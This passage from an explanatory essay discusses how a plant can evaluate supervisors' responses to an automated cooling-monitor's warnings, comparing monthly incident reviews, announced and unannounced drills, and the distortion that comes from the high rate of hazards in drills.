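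The monthly review should also include incidents, since they show how much harm a dismissal can do, but reviewers should keep them out of the sample when they calculate how often dismissals are wrong. Reviewers would also find needless stops by checking a few warnings that supervisors obeyed, and missed hazards by checking a few periods without warnings.

Morey and colleagues warn in AI Frontiers that fixes can introduce new faults and that no test finds every fault. They say that, as well as fixing faults, companies should help people recognise and recover from unexpected failures. If the plant adjusts the monitor to allow for warm rivers, it still needs supervisors who read the flow meter when the valve opens for some other reason.

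### How drills differ from a night shift

A supervisor who knows she is being tested will probably look for the trick. NIST, the US standards institute, accepts this when it tests robots and their remote operators, and does not try to surprise anyone. Operators practise the tasks beforehand, and the results show what they and the robot can do reliably. Similarly, an announced test of a warning channel shows whether Ines can recognise a blockage, but not whether she would bother to check at 3.10 while reactor 1 is starting up.

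Staff behave more as they ordinarily would in unannounced drills, but once they know that drills happen, they may begin to treat strange warnings as tests and respond less urgently, which would be dangerous. The plant should therefore require everyone to treat a warning as real until somebody has confirmed that it isn't. Hunter and colleagues also worry that staff may become anxious if they feel someone could trick them at any moment. The plant can estimate how much a test changes behaviour by comparing responses in the test with responses on real nights. If supervisors open the flow meter after 90 per cent of simulated warnings but 30 per cent of real ones, the simulator results are a poor guide to what happens on the night shift.

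Drills also contain far too many hazards. At the 5 per cent setting, only 3.5 per cent of the cooling monitor's warnings are correct. To collect 100 correct warnings, the plant would have to simulate nearly 2,900 warnings, which would take almost 480 hours at ten minutes each. Designers therefore make blockages much more common, and people who frequently find blockages come to expect them. In a laboratory experiment that Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner published in 2005, people missed about 7 per cent of targets when half of the images contained one, and about 30 per cent when only one image in a hundred did.

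Supervisors will therefore probably accept more warnings, both correct and wrong, in a drill than at work. The plant can reduce this problem by scattering the test cases through long, uneventful sessions. It can also use the simulator mainly to compare two versions of a warning, since the extra hazards affect both. The monthly review can then be used to estimate how often supervisors dismiss correct warnings on real shifts.
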